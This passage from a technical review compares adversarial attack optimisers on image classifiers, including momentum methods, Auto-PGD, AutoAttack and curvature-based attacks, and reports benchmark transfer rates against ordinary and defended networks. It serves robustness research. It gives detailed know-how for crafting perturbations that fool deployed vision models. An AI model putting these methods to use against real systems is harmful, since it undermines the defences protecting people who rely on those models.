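| ResNet-152 to Inception v3 | 20.8% | 53.8% | 50.1% | 78.9% | −4.2 |
| Six surrogates to Inception v3 | 43.7% | 69.9% | 71.4% | 80.7% | −16.9 |
| Six surrogates to Inception v3, adversarially trained (three-model ensemble) | 12.9% | 36.3% | 22.8% | 44.6% | −1.6 |

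The joint gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains for eight of the 12 pairs of a single surrogate and an ordinary target, equal for one and smaller for three. When each of seven models was attacked using the other six as surrogates, the joint gain was smaller than the sum for six of the seven targets.

The third row shows one reason for the shortfalls. Adding both separate gains to 43.7% would give 97.6%, so almost every attack would have to succeed. The two gains have to overlap more when the initial attack is stronger.

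The number of steps also affects how much momentum helps. The paper reports attacks on six surrogates with 15 to 31 steps. With diverse inputs but no momentum, transfer kept improving as the number of steps grew, and momentum's advantage shrank. Plain I-FGSM transfers worse with more steps, so random resizing seems to prevent some of the same overfitting that momentum prevents. A test at ten steps may therefore overstate what momentum would add to a longer attack with diverse inputs.

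### Four transformations on one surrogate

A more recent experiment by Tao and colleagues covers all four transformations. The table gives success rates with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target. In the same paper, momentum alone raises the plain attack's success rate from 20.6% to 36.8%, a gain of 16.2 points.

| Transformation | Without momentum | With momentum | Gain from the transformation alone | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain | Difference |
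|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse inputs | 35.6% | 54.9% | 15.0 | 31.2 | 34.3 | +3.1 |
| Translation | 23.4% | 34.1% | 2.8 | 19.0 | 13.5 | −5.5 |
| Scale | 29.6% | 52.6% | 9.0 | 25.2 | 32.0 | +6.8 |
| Admix | 37.9% | 63.0% | 17.3 | 33.5 | 42.4 | +8.9 |

Combining momentum with three of the transformations yields more than the sum of their separate gains, while combining it with translation yields less. Momentum adds 25.1 points to Admix and 10.7 to translation.

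Without momentum, none of the transformations clearly beats momentum alone. Admix is 1.1 points ahead, while diverse inputs and the scale method do worse. These methods normally include momentum, so when one of them has a high success rate, a good deal of it is due to momentum.

The rows appear to share one setting, because Tao and colleagues use the same perturbation budget, number of steps and images throughout their main experiments. They don't say whether the versions without momentum start from the clean image, as I-FGSM does, or from a random point, as PGD does. The starting point makes little difference on this target, where I-FGSM scored 20.6% and PGD 20.5%.

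Chance could explain the smallest differences. If the four success rates were independent, each number in the last column would have a standard error of about 3 points with 1,000 images. The true error is probably smaller because all the attacks used the same images. Each difference also has the same sign on two attention-based targets, ViT-S (+3.6 for diverse inputs, −2.2 for translation, +0.4 for scale and +3.3 for Admix) and Swin-T (+2.0, −5.8, +2.1 and +3.0, in the same order).

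The pattern also depends on measuring gains in percentage points. As a ratio of success rates, momentum's effect is largest with no transformation. It multiplies the rate by 1.79 with none, 1.78 with scaling, 1.66 with Admix, 1.54 with diverse inputs and 1.46 with translation. Comparing odds, meaning successes per failure, allows for the limit at 100%. Momentum multiplies the odds by about 2.2 with either no transformation or diverse inputs, 2.6 with scaling, 2.8 with Admix and 1.7 with translation. On every measure, momentum helps less with translation than with no transformation. The evidence that momentum and a transformation strengthen each other is best for Admix and scaling, and weak for diverse inputs.

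The scale method uses the same five copies at every step, so momentum has no random variation to average out, yet the scale method shows a larger difference than diverse inputs. This counts against random draws as the main explanation. It remains unclear why fixed copies and momentum work so well together.

### Why translation falls short

In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, translation with momentum does worse than momentum alone on six of the seven targets, including Inception v3 (34.1% against 36.8%). The exception is ViT-S. In contrast, Dong, Pang and colleagues found that their blur improved MI-FGSM on every ordinary target.

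The newer experiment has half the budget of the older one, a different surrogate and smaller images, at 224 by 224 pixels instead of 299 by 299. A kernel of a given size covers more of a small image, so it blurs away more detail. The original method has two standard kernels, and Tao and colleagues don't say which they used. The 15 by 15 kernel, meant for defended models, could easily hurt transfer to undefended ones.

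The newer comparison targets only ordinary models, but the blur is mainly meant to fool defended ones. The shortfall of 5.5 points is therefore no reason to leave the blur out of an attack on an adversarially trained network. A similar four-way comparison on defended targets would be more informative, and it would have to include the blurred I-FGSM that the 2019 experiments omitted.

### Counting the gradients

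Momentum needs no extra gradients, so comparing a transformation with and without it is fair. Comparisons between transformations are unfair because some need more gradients than others. Over ten steps, diverse inputs and translation need 10 gradients each, the scale method 50 and Admix 150, assuming Tao and colleagues kept the original numbers of copies, which they don't list. With momentum, diverse inputs reached 54.9% on Inception v3, while the scale method reached 52.6% with five times as many gradients.

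Admix with momentum, at 63.0%, is about level with the neighbourhood sampling attack NCS, which needs a similar amount of computation. Combining them brought little further gain on this target:

| Attack | Success on Inception v3 |
|---|---|
| NCS | 62.8% |
| NCS with diverse inputs | 61.9% |
| NCS with translation | 47.5% |
| NCS with scale | 62.8% |
| NCS with Admix | 64.2% |

Sampling nearby points and altering the image both average the surrogate's response over variations of the input, so their overlap isn't surprising. But the overlap isn't complete on every target, since diverse inputs still raised NCS from about 35.5% to 38.8% on ViT-S.

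In the same experiment, the benefit of AdaMI's scaling of individual pixels depended on the input transformation used with it. Compared with MI-FGSM on Inception v3, AdaMI raised success by 3.6 points with diverse inputs and 3.0 with translation, made no difference with the scale method, and lowered success by 0.2 points with Admix.

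## Momentum and curvature when the attacker has the model

Most of the iterative attacks described so far fool their own surrogate almost every time, so white-box success on an ordinary network can't show which optimiser is stronger. One remedy is to attack networks trained to resist attacks, where even good attacks often fail. Evaluations of such networks usually report robust accuracy, the share of pictures the network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The other remedy is to measure the smallest perturbation that works. If one attack needs a perturbation of 2 and another needs 6, the first is stronger, but both count as successes under a budget of 16.

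Both measures depend on the attack as well as the network. Finding the smallest perturbation exactly is infeasible for large networks, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate its size. A weak optimiser makes a network look safer than it is because it finds larger perturbations than the attacker needs.

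### Three optimisers, one result

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen label. Instead of fixing a budget, they put the size of the perturbation into the objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f is designed to be zero or negative only when the network outputs the chosen label. Their preferred version is the highest other logit minus the chosen class's logit, or zero if that is negative. The constant c sets how much the label matters relative to the distance. They searched for the best c in 20 rounds of 10,000 iterations each, for a total of 200,000 gradients per picture, while MI-FGSM usually needs ten.

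Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam converged substantially faster, reaching 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. With so many iterations, using past gradients evidently affected the attack's speed but not the quality of its result. This fits the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that attacks using only gradients end at similar losses. The comparison is little evidence about ten-step attacks, where speed and quality are hard to separate. Carlini and Wagner give no figures comparing the three methods.

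They do give figures for the choice of objective, which show that attacks with the same success rate can need perturbations of different sizes. On handwritten digits, with the target class chosen at random, cross-entropy and the logit difference both succeeded every time. The average perturbation had a length of 4.35 with cross-entropy, 25% more than the 3.47 with the logit difference.

Carlini and Wagner also warn that clipping can interfere with momentum. Suppose a pixel is at 250 and momentum moves it up by 10. Clipping puts it at 255, but the accumulated momentum still includes the full movement of 10, so later steps keep pushing the pixel against the limit. They avoided this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising w instead. In their tests with the best objective, though, Adam with clipping after each step found perturbations with an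 average length of 3.41, slightly shorter than the 3.47 with tanh.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

An attack with a fixed budget has a different difficulty, which is choosing the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed Auto-PGD to choose it automatically, so that the user sets only the number of iterations. Each iteration has two parts:

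zₖ₊₁ = Clip{xₖ + η · sign(∇J(xₖ, y))}
xₖ₊₁ = Clip{xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)}

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous movement, which is the momentum term. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. Because these early steps are so large, Croce and Hein added momentum to keep some influence from the previous steps.

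The attack reviews its progress at set checkpoints, which come closer together as it goes on. With 100 iterations, they fall after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

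In the first stage, for example, the attack keeps its step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. After each halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. At the end it outputs the highest-loss image it found, whereas MI-FGSM outputs its last one. With a budget of 8, the step size starts at 16 and would fall to 0.06 if the attack halved it at every checkpoint. The attack uses large steps to explore the permitted box and small ones to approach a local maximum of the loss.

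In the two-pixel example, with a constant step size of 1 in place of this schedule, Auto-PGD's momentum gives:

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Movement | Total change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, +1) | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| 3 | (+1, −1) | (0.625, −0.5) | (1.125, 1.5) |

The result is close to the plain attack's (1, 1) and far from MI-FGSM's (3, 3). Auto-PGD's momentum shortens a reversal but doesn't prevent it.

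### What momentum adds on robust models

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on 43 networks designed to resist per-pixel attacks. They ran PGD with and without the same momentum term, at three fixed step sizes. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. These are some of the robust accuracies with cross-entropy as the loss:

| Network | PGD, step ε/4 | With momentum, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | With momentum, step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
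|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 45.0% | 44.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 31.9% | 30.9% |
| Handwritten digits, fast adversarial training | 87.4% | 86.3% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, feature-scattering training | 66.8% | 66.5% | 57.3% | 61.2% | 62.0% |

At a well-chosen step size, momentum makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10. With steps of ε/4, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.1 points across the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at a budget of 8. On the nine networks for handwritten digits, the reduction ranged from 0 to 1.2 points.

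Momentum matters more when the step is too large. With steps of 2ε, it strengthened the attack on 18 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks, usually by about a point. A plain step of that size sends every pixel to one of its two limits, whatever its current value. If the gradient's sign alternates, the pixel jumps between −ε and ε, but with momentum it eventually swings between about −0.43ε and 0.43ε. The attack can then reach pixel values between the limits, and part of the benefit may come simply from the shorter movements.

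On the other seven networks, momentum weakened the large-step attack, as in the last row of the table. For all seven, the plain attack with steps of 2ε was the best of the six fixed versions. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient works poorly, and that huge steps do better because they amount to a partly informed random search. Momentum would narrow that search by damping the jumps.

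PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 was the best of the six fixed-step versions overall, leaving an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD left 54.00% and beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks. In a separate test with budgets of 25 to 1,000 iterations, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at every budget, while the fixed-step attacks soon stopped improving.

Auto-PGD's gain over PGD with the same momentum must come from its step sizes, its restarts from the best image, or both. Croce and Hein didn't test Auto-PGD without momentum, so momentum's contribution to Auto-PGD is unknown. Their results for PGD suggest that momentum helps mostly in the early stage, when steps are large. These results don't show how well MI-FGSM would do on robust models, because it retains past gradients for much longer.

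### The loss matters more than the optimiser

Croce and Hein found a larger improvement by changing the loss. When a network is very confident, the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer may round it to zero. Its sign is then zero too, and accumulating zeros doesn't help an attack with momentum. This is one form of gradient masking, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as a defence that hides meaningful gradients from the attacker.

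The replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

where z_y is the true class's logit. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the true class has the 5, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 10 would make the network far more confident without changing any of its labels, and the loss would still be −0.5.

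With this loss, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD fell from 54.00% to 48.53%. This 5.5-point improvement is more than six times what Auto-PGD gained over the best fixed-step attack with cross-entropy. In one extreme case, a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 89.5% with cross-entropy and 0% with a targeted version of DLR. An evaluator who compared optimisers on that network using only cross-entropy would have missed that the loss was making the attack fail.

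No single attack was reliable on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with targeted DLR loss. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts against a network's robust accuracy if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. On 49 defended networks, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was more than ten percentage points lower.

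Square Attack shows why the mixture is useful. One defence made its classifier discontinuous, so gradients were little help. FAB had no effect on this defence. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

Auto-PGD and AutoAttack were still standard enough in 2025 that Tao and colleagues included both among their baselines, though to measure transfer from an ordinary network rather than to evaluate a defence.

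### Estimating curvature from past gradients

All these attacks follow slopes, but a second-derivative method also uses curvature, which indicates how soon a slope will level off. If the gradient along a line falls from 6 to 4 over one unit, it is falling by 2 per unit and should reach zero two units further on. Newton's method applies this reasoning in every direction at once, which requires the Hessian.

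The earliest attack on deep networks already used an approximation of it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a chosen label. L-BFGS estimates curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps, as in the example above, without computing the Hessian. Like momentum, it keeps information from past gradients, but it uses the differences between them rather than their sum.

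The perturbations were very small. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the root mean square change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 of the pixel range, or about 1.7 on the scale of 0 to 255. The transfer attacks above typically change pixels by 7 to 12. On handwritten digits, L-BFGS perturbations fooled the network they were crafted on for every picture, but their success on other networks varied widely. Perturbations from a network with two layers of 100 units fooled a similar one with layers of 200 units only 6.6% of the time, while the rate between two linear classifiers was as high as 87.1%. A perturbation that barely crosses one network's boundary fails on another network whose boundary lies slightly further out.

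*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that L-BFGS finds smaller perturbations than the sign attacks (FGSM and its iterative version) but takes longer. The smaller perturbations aren't evidence that curvature helps, because L-BFGS minimises the overall length of the change, while a sign step makes it as long as the step size allows.

Later attacks that don't use second derivatives did better than L-BFGS at finding small adversarial perturbations. Carlini and Wagner note that DeepFool, which treats the network as linear at each step, finds closer adversarial images than L-BFGS. They also report that their own attacks, which rely mostly on Adam, found smaller perturbations than earlier attacks in every comparison on ordinary networks. This shows that an attacker can do well without using curvature, but it doesn't prove that Adam is the better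 optimiser, because Carlini and Wagner's better objective probably also helped.

L-BFGS was also slow. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, says that using it for adversarial training on a large dataset would be almost impossible, since training needs new adversarial images for every input.

### Attacks that use the Hessian

There is a better case for curvature where the gradient is nearly zero. Adversarial training often flattens the loss around a training image, as *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) points out, which makes gradient attacks explore inefficiently. For a small perturbation δ,

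J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + gᵀδ + ½ · δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. If g is zero, only the last term can raise the loss. For a fixed length, the best direction is then the one in which the loss curves upwards most strongly, known as the top eigenvector of H.

Computing eigenvectors exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the cube is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵. The paper instead approximates the direction from a random vector d and then updates the image with PGD. A random vector is a reasonable start because multiplying it by H stretches it towards the directions of strongest curvature. If the curvature is 10 along one axis and 1 along another, the vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), which is already close to the first axis. Two gradients, one at x and one a short distance away along d, are enough to estimate Hd.

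These are the approximate costs for an image of that size:

| Method | Gradients per step | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 | 150,528 |
| L-BFGS with the last ten steps | 1 or more | about 3 million |
| One Hessian-vector product | 2 | about 300,000 |
| Full Hessian, one column at a time | about 150,000 | about 22.7 billion |

The methods that need less computation are therefore practical, but the measured gains are mixed. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), second-derivative attacks did well on handwritten digits but were weaker than gradient attacks in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments. The paper offers two explanations. First, the Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has about 3,000 rows but a rank of at most ten, so the loss curves in no more than ten independent directions. This caused numerical problems for the solver, which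 approximates a Newton step. Second, the most effective attack moves the image towards the boundary between classes, which isn't necessarily the same as maximising the loss.

One would expect the low rank in networks built out of linear pieces. Within one piece, each logit is a linear function of the pixels, so all the curvature comes from combining ten logits into one loss. For cross-entropy, that curvature is never negative, which is another problem for Newton's method. With the two-class logistic loss discussed with AdaMI, a standard Newton step from a margin of 2 goes toward the point where the slope is zero. It moves the margin to about 3.1 and lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.04. An attacker has to reverse the step or limit its length, and the curvature no longer indicates where a maximum lies.

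Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, avoid inverting the Hessian, which they regard as the main computational burden. They used the resulting images to train networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and report that these networks were more robust to a wide range of attacks than networks trained with gradient-based images. This suggests that second-derivative examples are useful in training. It doesn't establish that they are stronger attacks for the same amount of computation, since a training set can benefit from examples that differ from the usual ones even if they are no harder.

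### Strength on one network, transfer to others

Auto-PGD is the strongest of the momentum attacks on robust models for which there is good evidence, so it makes a useful test of whether optimising well on one network helps on others. Tao and colleagues ran it with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, a budget of 8 and ten steps:

| Attack | ResNet-34 (the surrogate) | Inception v3 | Swin-T | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | FID |
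|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.7% | 20.5% | 12.2% | 8.8% | 13.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 20.6% | 13.5% | 8.8% | 11.7 |
| Auto-PGD | 99.6% | 20.8% | 11.5% | 8.2% | 10.5 |
| AutoAttack | 99.6% | 20.7% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 10.1 |

Auto-PGD transfers about as well as I-FGSM to Inception v3 and slightly worse to the other two targets, while MI-FGSM reached 36.8% on Inception v3 in the same test. AutoAttack, which adds three more attacks to Auto-PGD, transfers no better. It was built to find an image that fools the network under evaluation, regardless of how a second network responds to it.

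Auto-PGD and I-FGSM both reach 99.6% in the first column, so that column can't show which is stronger. The evidence that Auto-PGD is stronger comes from the robust models. Ten steps give Auto-PGD little time to adapt, since its rule would put checkpoints after steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Examples from a longer run might transfer differently.

Tao and colleagues didn't test why Auto-PGD's momentum fails to help, but judging by the update rule, the most likely reason is its short memory. If no clipping occurs and the step size is constant, each movement is a weighted average of past sign steps, with 75% of the weight on the latest, 19% on the one before and 6% on all earlier ones. The previous movement can't outweigh the latest sign, so between restarts every pixel moves in the same direction as it would under I-FGSM with the same gradient. In MI-FGSM, with μ = 1, a long run of earlier gradients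 can outweigh the latest one, and transfer fell when Dong and colleagues shortened that memory.

Auto-PGD also takes the sign of the gradient before averaging, so its accumulated updates don't distinguish a pixel with a strong, steady slope from one whose slope happened to be positive. Each restart returns the attack to the image with the highest loss on the surrogate. If some of the surrogate's peaks are absent from other networks, as Dong and colleagues suggest, choosing the highest peak and climbing it in smaller and smaller steps could make the perturbation more specific to the surrogate.

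The size of the perturbation may matter too. Auto-PGD's FID of 10.5 is lower than I-FGSM's and about a third of MI-FGSM's. FID doesn't measure perturbation size directly, but smaller perturbations would be consistent with poor transfer.

Swapping parts between the two attacks would test these ideas. The first version of Auto-PGD would take the sign of MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient in the first line of its update and keep everything else. An increase in transfer would point to the form of momentum. If transfer stayed near 21%, a second version should keep the accumulated gradient but drop the restarts. Both versions should run for 10 and for 100 steps on a robust surrogate and an ordinary one, with the length of each perturbation reported, to also show how each change affects white-box strength.

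## What common benchmarks found

Most of the success rates above come from papers that introduced a new attack and chose their own surrogates, targets and attacks for comparison. Two benchmarks each tested many attacks under the same conditions. In both, adding momentum improves the plain iterative attack on average when the budget limits the change to each pixel. The benefit varies a good deal with the surrogate, the target and the rest of the attack, each of which often matters more than the kind of momentum.

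### TA-Bench and its ten surrogates

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 attacks. They chose 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all ten of their main networks classified correctly, set the budget to 8 and ran each attack for 100 steps of size 1. Each network served in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as targets. Five of the ten networks were convolutional and four were vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and relate the patches through attention. The tenth, MLP-Mixer, uses neither convolution nor attention. The results are the targets' average accuracy on the attacked pictures, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

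Without input transformations, average accuracy was 91.58% under I-FGSM, 87.79% under NI-FGSM and 87.64% under both MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, which looks ahead along the previous gradient. Momentum thus raised the share of successful attacks from 8.4% to about 12%, whichever kind the attack used. PI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by almost 16 points on Inception v4 in the paper that introduced it. That test used ten larger steps, a budget of 16 and a single surrogate, any of which could explain the difference.

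Li and colleagues then searched for the best combination of optimiser and transformations, using only one altered copy of the picture per step. The strongest attacks added random noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized the picture with padding, and shifted it. Average accuracy fell to 42.42% with PI-FGSM, 42.45% with NI-FGSM and 42.46% with MI-FGSM. These results differ by at most 0.04 points, or about two pictures in 5,000. Adding Admix to the best combination weakened it by 1.7 points, although Admix was the strongest single transformation in the earlier comparisons.

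It is less clear how much momentum adds to these four transformations. For the per-pixel limit, the detailed table lists only the weakest and strongest combinations, which exclude the version without momentum. If the strongest group is the top ten, that version left accuracy at 43.37% or higher, so adding momentum lowered accuracy by at least another 0.9 points.

For an L2 limit of 5, the paper reports accuracy of 56.09% without momentum and 55.61% to 55.76% with the three kinds of momentum. Without transformations, momentum made no real difference, at 92.31% for I-FGSM and 92.34% for MI-FGSM.

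Those L2 results fit the view that momentum helps largely by making perturbations longer. With 100 steps of length 1 and a limit of 5, even an attack that often changes direction has time to reach the limit, so the perturbations with and without momentum probably ended up about equally long. In the L2 test by Dong and colleagues, ten steps could cover the full distance only if they all pointed the same way, and momentum added 28 points on Inception v4. But Li and colleagues don't report the lengths, so this is an inference.

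The L2 average also hides opposite effects on different surrogates. These are some of the average accuracies with the four transformations:

| Surrogate | Without momentum | With MI-FGSM's momentum |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46.50% | 42.72% |
| VGG-19 | 59.08% | 55.89% |
| Inception v3 | 74.34% | 72.71% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 43.64% | 45.28% |
| Swin-B | 60.22% | 64.49% |

Momentum strengthened the attack for five of the ten surrogates and weakened it for the other five. It helped with all three of the older convolutional networks at the top of the table, and most of the evidence for momentum comes from networks like these. The experiment would have shown a gain of 3.8 points if it had used only ResNet-50, and a loss of 4.3 points if it had used only Swin-B.

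### Surrogates and targets

Under the per-pixel limit, changing the surrogate mattered far more than changing the kind of momentum. With the best combination of transformations, the target models' average accuracy ranged from 32.74% with ViT-B, a vision transformer, as the surrogate to 58.62% with Inception v3. Many of the experiments described above used Inception v3, which was the least effective of the ten surrogates here.

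The best surrogate also depends on the targets. Li and colleagues compared ResNet-50 and ViT-B using an attack that draws more of its gradient from a network's skip connections. Perturbations from ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 2.72% on VGG-19 and 7.92% on Inception v3, both older convolutional networks, while those from ViT-B left both above 28%. But across all nine targets, ViT-B lowered average accuracy further, to 28.80% compared with 31.97% for ResNet-50.

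Adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool. Three of them averaged 96.25% accuracy under I-FGSM and 94.72% under the best combination, so the large gains on ordinary networks hardly carried over at this budget.

### Baselines with the same number of gradients

TA-Bench also ran a test much like the one suggested earlier, comparing variance tuning with a simple attack that averaged gradients over the same number of noisy copies. Li and colleagues built matching baselines for two other attacks, one that penalises interactions between pixels and one based on integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two images. All three baselines reduced the targets' accuracy more than the methods they were meant to match, under both the per-pixel and the L2 limit.

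The result for variance tuning agrees with the earlier algebra, in which most of the corrections cancel and leave a sum of averaged gradients. It suggests that the averaging produces most of the benefit, as Li and colleagues conclude. It shows that the correction term isn't needed, not that variance tuning is a worse choice than MI-FGSM.

A weak starting attack can also make a new method look better than it is. NAA, which attacks features inside the network, reduced average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65% when Li and colleagues added it to I-FGSM. When they added it to their best combination, accuracy was 42.60%, slightly higher than the 42.42% without it. Most of the other methods that change the loss or the gradient computation also lost much of their advantage, though three still helped on the surrogates they suited.

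### The 2026 benchmark

The review by Wang, Ge and colleagues covers more attacks than TA-Bench but crafts most of them on a single surrogate, ResNet-50. It uses 1,000 pictures, a budget of 16 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. The published averages cover 13 models: the surrogate, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. Nearly every attack fools the surrogate, which raises its average without saying anything about transfer. The last three columns below leave the surrogate out and average the published results within each group:

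| Attack | Published average | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| AI-FGTM | 36.3% | 45.0% | 21.4% | 30.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 39.9% | 54.3% | 25.3% | 31.0% |
| NI-FGSM | 40.0% | 54.9% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| Global initialisation | 44.7% | 62.4% | 30.6% | 34.5% |
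| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 54.7% | 76.9% | 44.4% | 40.6% |
| GRA | 67.9% | 83.3% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 86.8% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM, which gives MI-FGSM, raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on the convolutional networks, 10 on the transformers and 7 on the defences. FGSM beats I-FGSM on all 12 models other than the surrogate, which supports the advice in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) to try FGSM first when testing a model against transferred attacks. MI-FGSM beats FGSM on 11 of the 12. The exception is DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean images, against which FGSM succeeds 15.8% of the time and MI-FGSM 13.3%.

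The average for defences combines very different results. Momentum adds 16.2 points against NRP, which tries to remove the perturbation, but only 0.9 against an adversarially trained network. On that network, every attack in the table succeeds between 39.7% and 49.7% of the time. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, so these rates probably include many images that the network would misclassify even without an attack.

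AI-FGTM, the Adam attack with a tanh step, does worse than MI-FGSM on all 13 models. This is further evidence that Adam's second moment did not produce most of the gains that Zou and colleagues reported. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they also designed AI-FGTM to change pixels less, and the benchmark doesn't report perturbation size.

AdaMSI-FGM, the attack with gradient-dependent momentum, matches NI-FGSM overall. It beats MI-FGSM by 4.7 points on the convolutional networks and 2.4 on the transformers, but trails it by 0.5 on the defences. In its original paper, its gains were more consistent on adversarially trained targets. The two evaluations used different surrogates and defences, so its advantage apparently isn't consistently tied to one type of target.

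EMI-FGSM has a higher published average than VMI-FGSM because of its lead on convolutional networks. VMI-FGSM is slightly ahead on transformers and defences, so an attacker who expected a transformer would choose it despite its lower average, at least if computing time didn't matter.

The attacks at the bottom of the table sample several gradients per step, so their lead over MI-FGSM isn't due to better momentum alone. In their review, Wang, Ge and colleagues take the failure of AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM to beat VMI-FGSM as a sign that earlier work made unfair comparisons. Their own comparison is also unfair, because VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step and the other two compute one. The review recommends that researchers report how much computation their attacks use, but its own results tables list only success rates.

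GRA's lead over VMI-FGSM is more informative because both compute the same number of gradients, but GRA's larger sampling box may explain part of the lead. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* tested uniform sampling and found that success on ordinary models peaked when pixels varied by up to twice the perturbation budget. Success on adversarially trained models kept rising beyond that, but transfer declined once the limit exceeded 3.5 times the budget. VMI-FGSM's usual box is smaller than the best size for either group of models, while GRA's is at the upper end of the useful range.

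### Two attacks called PI-FGSM

The two benchmarks use the name PI-FGSM for different attacks. In TA-Bench, it means the pre-gradient momentum attack described earlier. In the 2026 review, it means a patch-wise attack that takes enlarged steps and spreads any change beyond a pixel's budget to the surrounding pixels. The patch-wise update has no running sum of gradients.

The patch-wise attack has an average success rate of 44.7%, 6.4 points above MI-FGSM. It does better than MI-FGSM on convolutional networks and defences but worse on transformers, where it averages 19.8%. These results don't apply to looking ahead along the previous gradient, which TA-Bench found no better than MI-FGSM when used alone. The review's table of gradient attacks doesn't include the momentum version.

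### Transformations and extra surrogates

The review runs its input transformations with MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM's average success rate rises from 38.3% to 49.6% with random resizing and padding, to 47.9% with the scale method and to 56.6% with Admix. The gradient blur barely changes the overall average, at 38.8%, but its effect differs between groups. Success falls from 49.6% to 47.9% on convolutional networks and from 22.8% to 18.5% on transformers, but rises from 31.5% to 37.7% on defences. The blur would therefore have looked harmful in a test without defences.

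Adding surrogates can work as well as some sampling methods. A standard ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 succeeds on 54.4% of images against transformers and 50.4% against defences. Both rates are higher than VMI-FGSM's with one surrogate, and the ensemble needs about a fifth as many gradients if it uses ten-step MI-FGSM, the review's default. GRA with one surrogate does better than the ensemble on both groups. The published ensemble average of 66.8% is less useful for this comparison because four of the 13 models it covers are the surrogates themselves.

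### Choosing the wrong label

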